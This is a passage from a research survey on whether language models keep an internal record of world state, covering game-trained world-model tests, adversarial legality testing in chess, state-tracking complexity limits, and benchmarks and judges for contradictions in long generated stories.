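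The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't follow the real ones. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could have caused this, the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

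They then forced the models to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 74% of its routes even when 75% of the turns were random.

The shortest-path model's low recall is partly due to how the test treats inefficient turns. Even a model that has learned the streets well would give a legal but wasteful turn a very low probability, and the test counts that as rejecting the turn. This can't explain the compression failures, because both routes in a pair have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same turns are wasteful for both.

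The compression test is strict, though. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations for each pair, and a single disagreement makes that pair's score zero. If each continuation had 40 steps, a model that treated two histories differently at only one step in 1,000 would pass only about 30% of the time ($0.999^{1200}$). A score of 0.10 therefore shows that most sets of 30 continuations contain at least one disagreement, but not that the model gets the location wrong 90% of the time.

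The Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and still produced valid games after detours. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. Random play takes a model to the same board by many routes, while good players keep to a small part of the game. The quality of a model's internal representation seems to depend on how much of the world its training data covers.

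### Planets and hostile opponents

Vafa and others later asked whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has learned the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers give a trained model a little information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate towards Newton's forces. The orbit model predicted trajectories very well, but its force predictions followed a nonsensical law. In the same paper, models that scored better on this test also did better after further training on tasks that depend on the underlying world.

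The taxi models lacked a consistent record of where they were, whereas the orbit model may have represented every planet's position correctly without learning the force law that governs the planets' motion. The positions matter more for representing a situation, though the force law would matter for questions about what would happen if the sun's mass doubled.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the 1% threshold because it is arbitrary. They propose a test that doesn't need one. A model is sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal history:

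$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s$$

A model is sound if its move $m(s)$ is in the set of legal moves $W(s)$ for every position $s$, so one illegal move disproves soundness. Researchers trained 24 small transformers on chess games and had each play black against opponents designed to draw out an illegal move. The strongest opponent always made the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

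None of the models was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this opponent, although the models with large training sets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, making illegal moves in about 38% of games, but the figure rose to 86% when those games began with 60 random moves. Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded the 150 moves allowed in training, which suggests that they did not rely only on the position of the pieces.

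Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the models use the boards that probes find in them. An opponent that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was fairly ineffective. When it did force an illegal move from a model with a large training set, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the model had the information it needed to avoid it. Training the models to predict the board as well as the next move hardly helped.

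The apparent conflict with the Othello edits may arise because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the model has already computed its move. The model may not use board information that remains there, even if its middle layers relied on it. The Othello edits began in the middle layers or earlier. Editing the board representation in those layers of the chess models would test more directly whether the models use it.

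### Swaps and the number of layers

In Othello, the effect of a move depends on the whole board, so two moves rarely combine into anything simpler. Swaps are easier, because a model can combine them in pairs without working out the states in between. If $a_i$ is the $i$th rearrangement, four of them reduce to two:

$$a_4 \circ a_3 \circ a_2 \circ a_1 = (a_4 \circ a_3) \circ (a_2 \circ a_1)$$

Each round of combining neighbours in this way halves the number of rearrangements, so a hundred swaps take seven rounds and a thousand take ten. A model can therefore finish in far fewer layers than there are swaps.

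Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers trained on this task learn one of two methods. The first closely resembles the pairwise method. The second works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 of the 120 for five cups), and then uses pairwise combination to choose among the rest. Models that learned the first method tended to learn faster and do better on longer sequences. The researchers could steer a model towards either method by first training it on a different task.

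Neither method goes through the states one by one, so a probe could find the correct final order even if the model had never represented the order after, say, the 37th swap.

The method needs more layers as the text gets longer. Vafa and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and others that fairly shallow transformers can in theory track any system with finitely many states, but in general the number of layers has to grow with the length of the sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision grows only slowly with the text. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If it is, no such transformer can track five cups through sequences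 of every length.

This limit matters little for short texts. Each extra round of combination doubles the number of swaps a model can handle, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle follow far more swaps than any novel contains. The limit also doesn't apply when there are four or fewer objects, or when the text states each new value directly. When a current model loses track of a few hundred changes, the cause is more likely to be what it learned than how many layers it has.

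Written reasoning removes this limit, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in later work. They proved that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if it can write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. They also showed that a token count that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds little, so the model has to keep writing as the changes come in. When the model reads back a state it has written, its early layers get the finished result that Othello-GPT's early layers lack.

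### From one game to prose

The Othello results show that training on next-token prediction alone can lead a model to record a hidden state and use it. They don't show how often this happens in a model trained on ordinary text. Every token in an Othello game changes the board, and the board determines which tokens can follow. In a novel, most sentences don't change where a key is, and hundreds of pages may pass before its location affects a single word. Keeping track of the location therefore improves a model's predictions much less.

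A toy model can also use all its capacity for one task, while a general model has to divide its capacity among many subjects. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, is far too large for its task and has room for thousands of special rules. When Yuan and Søgaard trained models on Othello, those already trained on language often made more errors than those that started from random weights, especially with little data.

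To get closer to the variety of real text, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on two games at once. In one pair, both games had the same legal moves but different rules for flipping discs, so the same moves could lead to different boards. The model used nearly the same board representation for both. Probes trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes, and a small circuit in the middle layers determined which game's rules applied. In another pair, the games were identical except for scrambled square names. The two representations matched almost exactly after a rotation, so the model had learned something more general than the tokens.

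This suggests that a general model could use one format for many kinds of situation. But the two games always shared a board, and Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games in one small architecture. With a third variant, whose rules differed more, the model kept only the standard board when a long sequence was legal in both games, and a probe for the variant's board fell to about 67% accuracy. If general models do the same, they may keep the usual interpretation of a story and lose an unusual one that the text still allows.

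The contrast between random and purposeful data seems the most relevant to prose. People write about keys in the places where keys usually are, and they describe events for a reason, much as champions choose moves and drivers choose short routes. Small models trained on purposeful data did well on typical sequences and badly on unusual ones. General models are trained on far more varied text, which should help, but they are still likely to be least consistent in situations that people seldom write about. Tang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models assemble the contents of a box when asked also suggests that these models don't keep a complete representation of the situation.

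### The two tests with a key and a coin

Researchers don't have to assume that results from games carry over, because they can put the compression and distinction tests to a general language model directly. Here are three short histories:

| History | Text | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | The key is in Box 1 and the coin is in Box 2. Move the key to Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 2. Put the coin in Box 1. | coin in Box 1, key in Box 2 |
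| B | The key and the coin are in Box 2. Move the coin to Box 1. | coin in Box 1, key in Box 2 |
| C | The key is in Box 1 and the coin is in Box 2. Move the key to Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 2. | coin in neither, key in Box 2 |

Histories A and B reach the same state, so they test compression. After either one, the model should accept "Remove the coin from Box 1" as a possible next step, reject "Remove the key from Box 1", and give the same answers about what each box contains. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B often leaves out an object that has been removed and put back, as the coin has in A but not in B, so it would probably fail this test.

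Histories A and C test distinction. Two single steps are possible after A but not after C: "Remove the coin from Box 1" and "Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 2". Suppose the model accepts the first step only after A but accepts the second after both histories. If we count only single steps, it has found one of the two real differences, so its recall is 1/2. Suppose it also accepts "Remove the key from Box 2" after A but rejects it after C, although the key is in Box 2 in both cases. Only one of the two differences it has found is now real, so its precision is 1/2.

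English doesn't forbid sentences as strictly as Othello forbids moves. A writer may tell someone to remove a coin that isn't there, so a sentence's probability is a poor guide to whether the model treats it as possible. Vafa and colleagues instead gave models statements about where three people sit and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole seating plan, but it scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. It failed a compression item if it answered inconsistently about any of five statements. If the inconsistencies were independent, it treated each statement consistently about 73% of the time ($0.73^5 \approx 0.21$). GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method would work just as well on current models.

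Another way to avoid a strict threshold is to compare the model's probabilities after the two histories. For a prompt $x$, such as "The coin is in Box", the difference is

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\,m(a \mid s_1 x) - m(a \mid s_2 x)\,\right|$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is 0 if the histories make no difference and 1 if the predictions don't overlap at all. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 90% and "2" a probability of 10% after A, and 99.5% and 0.5% after B. The 1% threshold would record a complete failure, because the model accepts "2" after one history and rejects it after the other. The difference is only 0.095, and the model's first choice is right both times.

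The histories in each pair should vary in length, wording and order, since a model could treat A and B differently just because B is shorter. A model that correctly works out every answer from the text when asked could still pass both tests. To check whether it stores the same state after A and B, researchers could copy the activations at the end of B into the run on A before asking any question. If the model relies on one stored state, its answers should stay the same, whereas copying the activations from C should remove the coin from every answer.

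## Contradictions in long stories, conversations and tasks

Researchers can also look for tracking failures by reading a model's long outputs instead of asking it questions. In one generated story, Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have matching emerald eyes. This is a lapse, a passage that contradicts the state the text has established. It could have at least four causes.

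| Cause | What happened | Likely answer if someone had paused the story and asked for Dorian's eye colour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The model never linked "blue" to Dorian | a guess |
| Failed update | A spell changed his eyes, but the model kept the old colour | the old colour |
| Failed retrieval | The model stored the link but didn't use it in the later sentence | the right colour |
| Choice of style | "Emerald" suited the sentence, or the change was a deliberate clue | the right colour, or an explanation of the change |

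Pausing the story to question the model would separate lapses it can correct from those it can't, but wouldn't fully settle whether it had kept a record of Dorian while writing. A model that works out answers on demand could look back at the text and say "blue" without having kept one. The studies of long stories don't include this test, so any explanation of the lapses has to rely on other clues, such as where they occur and what text the model had available.

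### ConStory-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often such lapses occur. Their test, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, and others give an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. OpenAI's o4-mini then acts as the judge. It searches each story for errors in five categories (timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narrative style) and quotes the passages that conflict. Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the score for each story is

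$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words}/10{,}000}$$

A model's score is the average over its stories. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest score, 0.113, or about one reported error in 88,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, or about one in 19,000. Both models, now more than a year old, wrote about 9,000 words per story. GPT-4o averaged only 1,241, so its score of 0.711 is weak evidence of how it would handle a long story.

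Errors in factual details and timelines made up about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude's. These categories are the closest to entity tracking, whereas a model can change tone suddenly without losing track of the situation. Most models also made more errors when the prompt gave only a premise. Claude's error score was 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening. This may be because a model given only a premise has to invent more facts and then stay consistent with them.

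The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. This is slower than one might expect. If each new passage had the same small chance $p$ of contradicting each earlier one, a story of $n$ passages would contain on average

$$p\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

contradictions, and doubling its length would roughly quadruple them. Proportional growth suggests that a new passage is not much more likely to go wrong when there are more facts to respect, at least in stories of this length.

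The positions of the errors are also evidence against a record that fades as the text gets longer. *Lost in Stories* reports positions for seven subtypes of error. In six of them, the original fact came 20% to 24% of the way through the story on average, and the contradiction came at 34% to 49%. Two points chosen at random would fall at 33% and 67% on average, so the contradictions came fairly early. The two passages were on average 23% to 31% of the story apart, which is under 3,000 words in a story of 9,000. Current models can easily attend to text that far back, so the models had not lost access to the original fact. In the seventh subtype, confusion about who is narrating, the gap was only 4.7%, which suggests a local slip.

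The researchers also measured how uncertain two small Qwen models were as they wrote. They used entropy, which is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when the model is certain and one bit when it is torn equally between two tokens. Average entropy was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text for one model, and 19% higher for the other. The researchers conclude that the models do not err unknowingly. However, names, dates and colours are harder to predict than most words even when they are correct. A fairer comparison would be with correct passages that restate the same kinds of fact. If those had lower entropy, the likeliest explanation would be that the model had failed to retrieve the fact, because a model with a clear but mistaken record should be confident.

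### What the judge counts

All these results depend on the judge. To check it, the researchers had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it did equally well on natural errors, GPT-5's true density would be

$$0.113 \times \frac{0.884}{0.55} \approx 0.18$$

or about one error in 55,000 words. Two professional web novelists found only 14% to 17% of the planted errors, but this is probably not the best that people can do. They were paid a dollar a story and finished in two days. If the stories had the usual length for the model that wrote them, about 5,400 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 72 hours.

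*Lost in Stories* gives one example of a detected error in each of its five categories, and three of them may not be errors. In one, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and later describes a night when it was full of life, which could be a memory. In another, a hitchhiker has been travelling since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says it has been about six years. The judge took the first phrase to mean ten years of travel, but it only dates the start to about 1990, so the two statements are consistent if the story takes place in 1996. In the third, a cabin trembles with a man's grief and the narrator then says "I". The judge reported a change of perspective, but the same first-person narrator could have described the cabin. The researchers acknowledge that their method also can't distinguish a deliberate contradiction, such as a surprise ending, from a mistake.

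In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked a judge to read complete stories of up to 100,000 words generated by an earlier version of their writing system.

| Length of story | Contradictions reported | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

In the table, the system's measured consistency improves as its stories get longer. Wan and Chen think this is more likely because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text than because the stories are more consistent. They also found that the released ConStory-Bench code counts how many of its 19 subtypes of error occur at least once, not how many errors there are. A story in which three characters change eye colour therefore gets the same score as a story in which one does, and the count misses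 more errors as stories get longer.

They propose having the judge read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge then has a similar amount of text to search for errors at every story length. To test whether it could still detect contradictions with the beginning of a story, they inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, up to about 101,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported every pair. A weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories and 53% in the longer ones.

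The inserted statements were easy to spot, though, and the judge raised many false alarms, reporting six of 24 inserted pairs that did not conflict as the type of contradiction under test. It also tended to report one contradiction under about four subtypes. The fixed window makes scores at different lengths easier to compare, but they are still not accurate counts of contradictions.

Scores for newer models show how much the results depend on the judge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, kept o4-mini as the judge and required at least 12,000 words. GPT-5 scored 0.20, Qwen3.5-Plus 0.33, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.66 and the small GPT-5.4 nano 0.08. They used only 20 prompts, so GPT-5's score represents about five errors and GPT-5.4 nano's about two, which is too few to rank them. Wan and Chen used a different judge, different instructions and a different mix of prompts. In their test,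 at about 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6.2, more than nine times its *ConWriter* score, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4. In one of their checks, changing how they marked the chapters to be judged nearly tripled the number of reported errors, while the share of reports that were correct hardly changed. A density of 0.1 or 6 therefore depends partly on the judge, and only scores from the same judge and instructions are worth comparing.

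### Recognising a contradiction

The judges are language models too, so it matters whether such models recognise contradictions. De Langis and colleagues borrowed their method from psychologists who study human readers. In one version of a story, Mary is a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. In the other, she never worries about her diet. In both versions, the order comes several sentences after the description of Mary and fits the sentences just before it, so only a reader who still has access to that description can notice the conflict. Albrecht and O'Brien introduced most of these stories in 1993 and found that people notice the conflict at once. The usual sign is that they take longer to read the sentence that contradicts the description.

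The method suits language models because the critical sentence is the same in both versions, so any difference in a model's activations there must come from the earlier text. All six models in the study gave the cheeseburger sentence and its counterparts a lower probability, on average, in the contradictory versions. Information about Mary's diet therefore affected the models' predictions at that sentence. Most of the models then rated both versions as almost equally coherent, and a missing representation of the situation is an unlikely explanation for those ratings.

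| Model | Rating of coherent stories (out of 7) | Rating of contradictory stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, with written reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 |

The researchers suggest that the information may have stayed at the critical sentence without the model retrieving it for its rating. That would explain why the probes at that sentence separated the two versions better than the ratings did. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 70B had one of the two best probe scores at the end of the story, and its ratings separated the versions most clearly. Written reasoning helped less than one might expect, and some of it treated harmless details as contradictions, such as a man doing extra workouts before and after his walks.

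The probes may also have detected something other than contradiction. To test this, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, which explains the conflict away. In Mary's case, a friend had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant her, so the cheeseburger is surprising but not contradictory. Probes separated the contradictory stories from the coherent ones 80% to 92% of the time, but from the explained ones only 41% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers suggest that the models register surprise and not contradiction. But if the probes had detected only surprise, they should have easily separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, and they did no better than chance there either. The explained stories may fall somewhere between the other two.

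It is hard to conclude more from 25 stories of each kind. Each of those scores is also a little too high, because it comes from the layer where the probe did best on the test stories. The models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed the larger ones to fit their hardware. Current models may do much better.

The probes did better when an event conflicted with its setting, such as rain in the desert, than when someone acted out of character. Human readers took about as long over both kinds, 1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds on average. This difference between the models and people is harder to explain by the ratings. A model can know from its training that deserts are dry, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. The models may therefore rely more on general knowledge and less on a record of the particular situation, although there were only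 10 stories of the first kind and 15 of the second.

### Small changes to a conversation

Changing one word in a conversation can change the situation it describes. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made seven kinds of small change to 77 short dialogues. They negated a statement, replaced an object, swapped two objects, changed a number, changed "all" to "some", changed "and" to "or", or added an odd detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap. In an example of negation, one speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other replies "he didn't" in one version and "he did" in the other. The model then answered a yes-or-no question about the situation.

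The best models answered 72% to 79% of the individual questions correctly, but they answered the original question and all its variants correctly in only 49% of cases. If errors were independent, a model that was right 75% of the time would get all five versions of a question right only 24% of the time ($0.75^5$), so the errors were concentrated in certain conversations.

Many of the errors seem to come from how the models answer questions rather than from how they track the situation. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 94% of the questions whose answer was "no" but 53% of those whose answer was "yes". The smallest Llama model scored 96% and 11%, so it must have answered "no" to nearly everything. Some questions also depend on what a speaker implies. If someone asks about oranges and the reply is "I left the watermelons there", a listener infers that there are no oranges, although the speaker doesn't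 say so. A model could track every stated fact and still miss that implication.

In a separate, more direct test of tracking, Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 of the dialogues off at successive points and asked what was true so far. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered about 85% of these questions correctly. The researchers also switched off the feed-forward network in Phi-3.5-mini one layer at a time, and doing this in any of seven layers made the model more accurate on the main test. This suggests that the intact model had information it wasn't using, because removing part of a network can't add a fact. But the change may only have shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" answers, which would raise a biased model's score without improving its use of the dialogue.

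The dialogues have only about 15 turns, and the models are old and mostly small. The study shows that such models can fail to respond to a one-word change even in a short dialogue. It doesn't show how often current models contradict themselves over a long conversation.

### Keeping the state in writing

Some systems reduce lapses by writing the state down. Wan and Chen built one called NSTAgent, which writes a novel chapter by chapter from a fixed outline. It keeps a written state with three parts: a description of each character's current situation, a list of past events, and a list of promises that the story still has to keep, such as an unanswered question. After each chapter $c_t$, the model submits a set of changes $\Delta_t$, and the program applies them to the state:

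$$s_t = \mathcal{U}(s_{t-1}, \Delta_t)$$

A model would need this rule to update an internal record, but here the record is text and a program applies the changes. The prompt for the next chapter contains the outline and the state but none of the earlier prose. The model can use tools to read or search earlier chapters.

Wan and Chen compared this system with one that rewrites a plain summary after every chapter. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words in the final part of each story, this time counting every reported contradiction.

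| Model and type of record | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured state | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured state | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the structured state reduced contradictions by 39% for DeepSeek and 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but at 10,000 words it made no significant difference for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the gain came from tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, the density of contradictions was 8.4 with the full system, 9.4 without the state, and 9.8 without these tools. Without the state, DeepSeek made more contradictions even though it looked things up 53 times per story instead of 31.

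ConWriter also keeps a written record and checks each scene against it before accepting the scene. It reduced the errors that o4-mini flagged in DeepSeek's 12,000-word stories from about 16 in 20 stories to about 8.

A consistent novel from such a system is weak evidence that the model has an internal representation of the story. The model starts chapter 40 from a new prompt, without its activations from chapter 1. Its only information about chapter 1 comes from the outline, the written state or a search. In one 110,700-word novel, the final written state was 18,500 words long, a sixth the length of the book. The summary system also has a written record, so the comparison shows which kind of notes works better but doesn't test what a model can do without them.

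The model still has to read each chapter correctly, work out what has changed and write the next chapter to match. This takes some understanding of the current situation, but only one chapter at a time.

A model that writes a whole story in one pass has no notes, but it can attend to every word it has written. At 10,000 words, DeepSeek made 9.3 errors per 10,000 words this way, almost the same as with the summary. It evidently contradicted its own text even though it could attend to all of it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the summary system also had an outline, which probably helped it.

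### Losing track during a long task

Working as an agent, DeepSeek made about 260 calls to write 100,000 words of a novel this way. In those calls it read and searched old chapters, wrote new ones and updated its state. Because the state is in plain text, researchers can see whether a lapse began in the state itself or in how the model used it. If the state were held only in the model's activations, they would need an intervention like Harding's correction test to find out.

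In one fantasy novel, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3. The system with the plain summary rewrote the singing as "pulsing" and "humming", and by chapter 8 its summary stated that the stone had never sung for the hero. Chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier event, which contradicted both chapters. In a 100,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a doctor says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave the date as 6 February 1963. Both are failed updates, because the system altered these facts when it rewrote its notes, although the story had not changed them. The model then followed the notes, so correcting them would probably have prevented both errors.

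The structured state can also preserve mistakes. In another story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 onwards. The model entered "Haldane" in the state, and every later chapter used that name. Either the state had no entry for Armitage and the model made up a new name instead of looking for the old one, or the state contained the name and the model failed to use it. A search would have found the right name in both cases, but GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searched. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version written with a summary.

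The list of unkept promises works like a to-do list, and it shows how an agent can lose track of steps it has written down. At the end of a 100,000-word novel, GPT-5.6 Luna's list still had 8.6 open items on average, and DeepSeek's had 9.2. Each item was in the prompt for every chapter after the model added it, so the model had the information. It may have failed to act on the items, or it may have kept the promises and forgotten to cross them off, which would be a failed update. Some novels also leave questions open on purpose, but the judge's reports suggest that not all of the open items were harmless. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge found almost as many abandoned plot threads with the list as with the plain summary (1.90 and 1.94 per 10,000 words of the final part).

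## How much a lapse should count against partial consistency

Wan and Chen's judge kept reporting contradictions in GPT-5.6 Luna's long novels. A reader could take these as proof that the model had only imitated consistency, or could point to the thousands of other sentences and conclude that the model had a good record with some errors.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that some lapses weaken the evidence from a model's correct answers. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then seemed to recognise that they didn't. In the researchers' view, nobody who could give the explanation would make this combination of right and wrong answers. They call such understanding "Potemkin", after the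 fake villages.

Their argument starts with why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake. Let $f$ be someone's interpretation of a concept, which marks each possible example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

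$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A language model's interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. If so, the model can answer every question in the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. When a model had classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, its further answers were only slightly more reliable.

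The models are old, and no group of people did the same tasks. The claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail rests on selected examples. The results also depend heavily on the test. When classifying their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, but o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write, answer and grade new exam questions.

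The study doesn't test entity tracking directly. Mancoridis and colleagues don't count a single fact, such as the year of Lincoln's birth, as a concept, and "the key is in Box 2" is a single fact. But the rule that moving an object takes it out of its old box is a concept, and a model might state this rule and fail to apply it. If a model follows a key from box to box but loses track when the story has a spanner instead, the failure suggests that its success depended on the word "key". This inference assumes that the change is trivial for the model as well as for a person.

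### Competence and performance

A lapse does not always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these, but much worse when Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and others replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without running code. A person can look back at the alphabet, so rearranging it makes the puzzle only a little harder.

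Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, which suggests that they know about gravity and have poor control of their hands.

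Millière and Rathkopf define competence for a machine as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it:

- The task may demand an unrelated skill. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked which sentence was better.
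- The model may have too little computation before it answers. One experimental model can process its internal state repeatedly before producing a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks".
- Another process may interfere. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) developed a general method, but memorised answers held back its performance until further training removed them.

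An awkward question format or interference can cause a lapse even when the model has a correct record of the situation. If the model had too little computation, it may never have built that record on that occasion, although it was able to. The glow-stick model could work out which objects were too big, but its early answer gives no reason to think it had already done so.

"Under ideal conditions" could also excuse any failure if nobody had to name the obstacle. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure remains. Researchers once suspected that only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking, so they taught a chimpanzee sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on the task. People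 and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and people did better despite their limited eyesight. Firestone therefore treats the networks' failure as a real lack of ability.

### Degrees and domains

A model might also have a record that explains only some of its answers. In an appendix on approximate matches, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept results well above chance as evidence that a network does more than memorise superficial statistics. But a network could get such results by combining a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, as Othello-GPT seems to do.

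Which cases a probe gets right matters more than how far above chance it scores. In the beaker study by Li, Nye and Andreas, the probe did well overall but almost always failed on the non-trivial cases. A partial match can therefore mean that the model has a partly accurate record of every beaker, or an accurate record of which beakers are empty and almost nothing about the rest.

The commercial models in the StateBench tests did well when the text stated an object's new location, but fell to chance in long texts when the location depended on the previous one. An average of the two results would describe neither, which is a reason to ask about each kind of state separately. However, researchers could divide the subject so finely that every failure falls outside the model's "domain". To avoid this, they should define the domain before testing, by something other than the model's success. For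 example, they could define it as "updates that state the new value", but not as "the stories the model gets right".

### Whether coherence norms apply

Philosophers have debated whether a language model that contradicts itself is doing anything wrong. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational systems from arational ones. An irrational system, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, breaks norms of rationality that apply to it. Those norms don't apply to an arational system, such as a toaster.

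Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms don't apply to models trained only to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, but a representation in such a model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. This holds even for a world model inside the network. If a false but simpler world model predicted the text better, it would not be defective. The training text is also full of contradictions, so there is no obvious reason to require coherence of a model that imitates it. Training for truthfulness can give the internal states a new purpose, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms then apply.

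They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement $p$. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of replies that agree when someone asks whether $p$ is true, and $ds(p)$ the total probability of replies that disagree. The strength of belief is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose that, for "the key is in Box 2", a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, with the rest going to evasive replies. Its strength of belief is 0.75. For "the key is not in Box 2", it gives "yes" and "no" 40% each, so its strength of belief is 0.5. The two strengths should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

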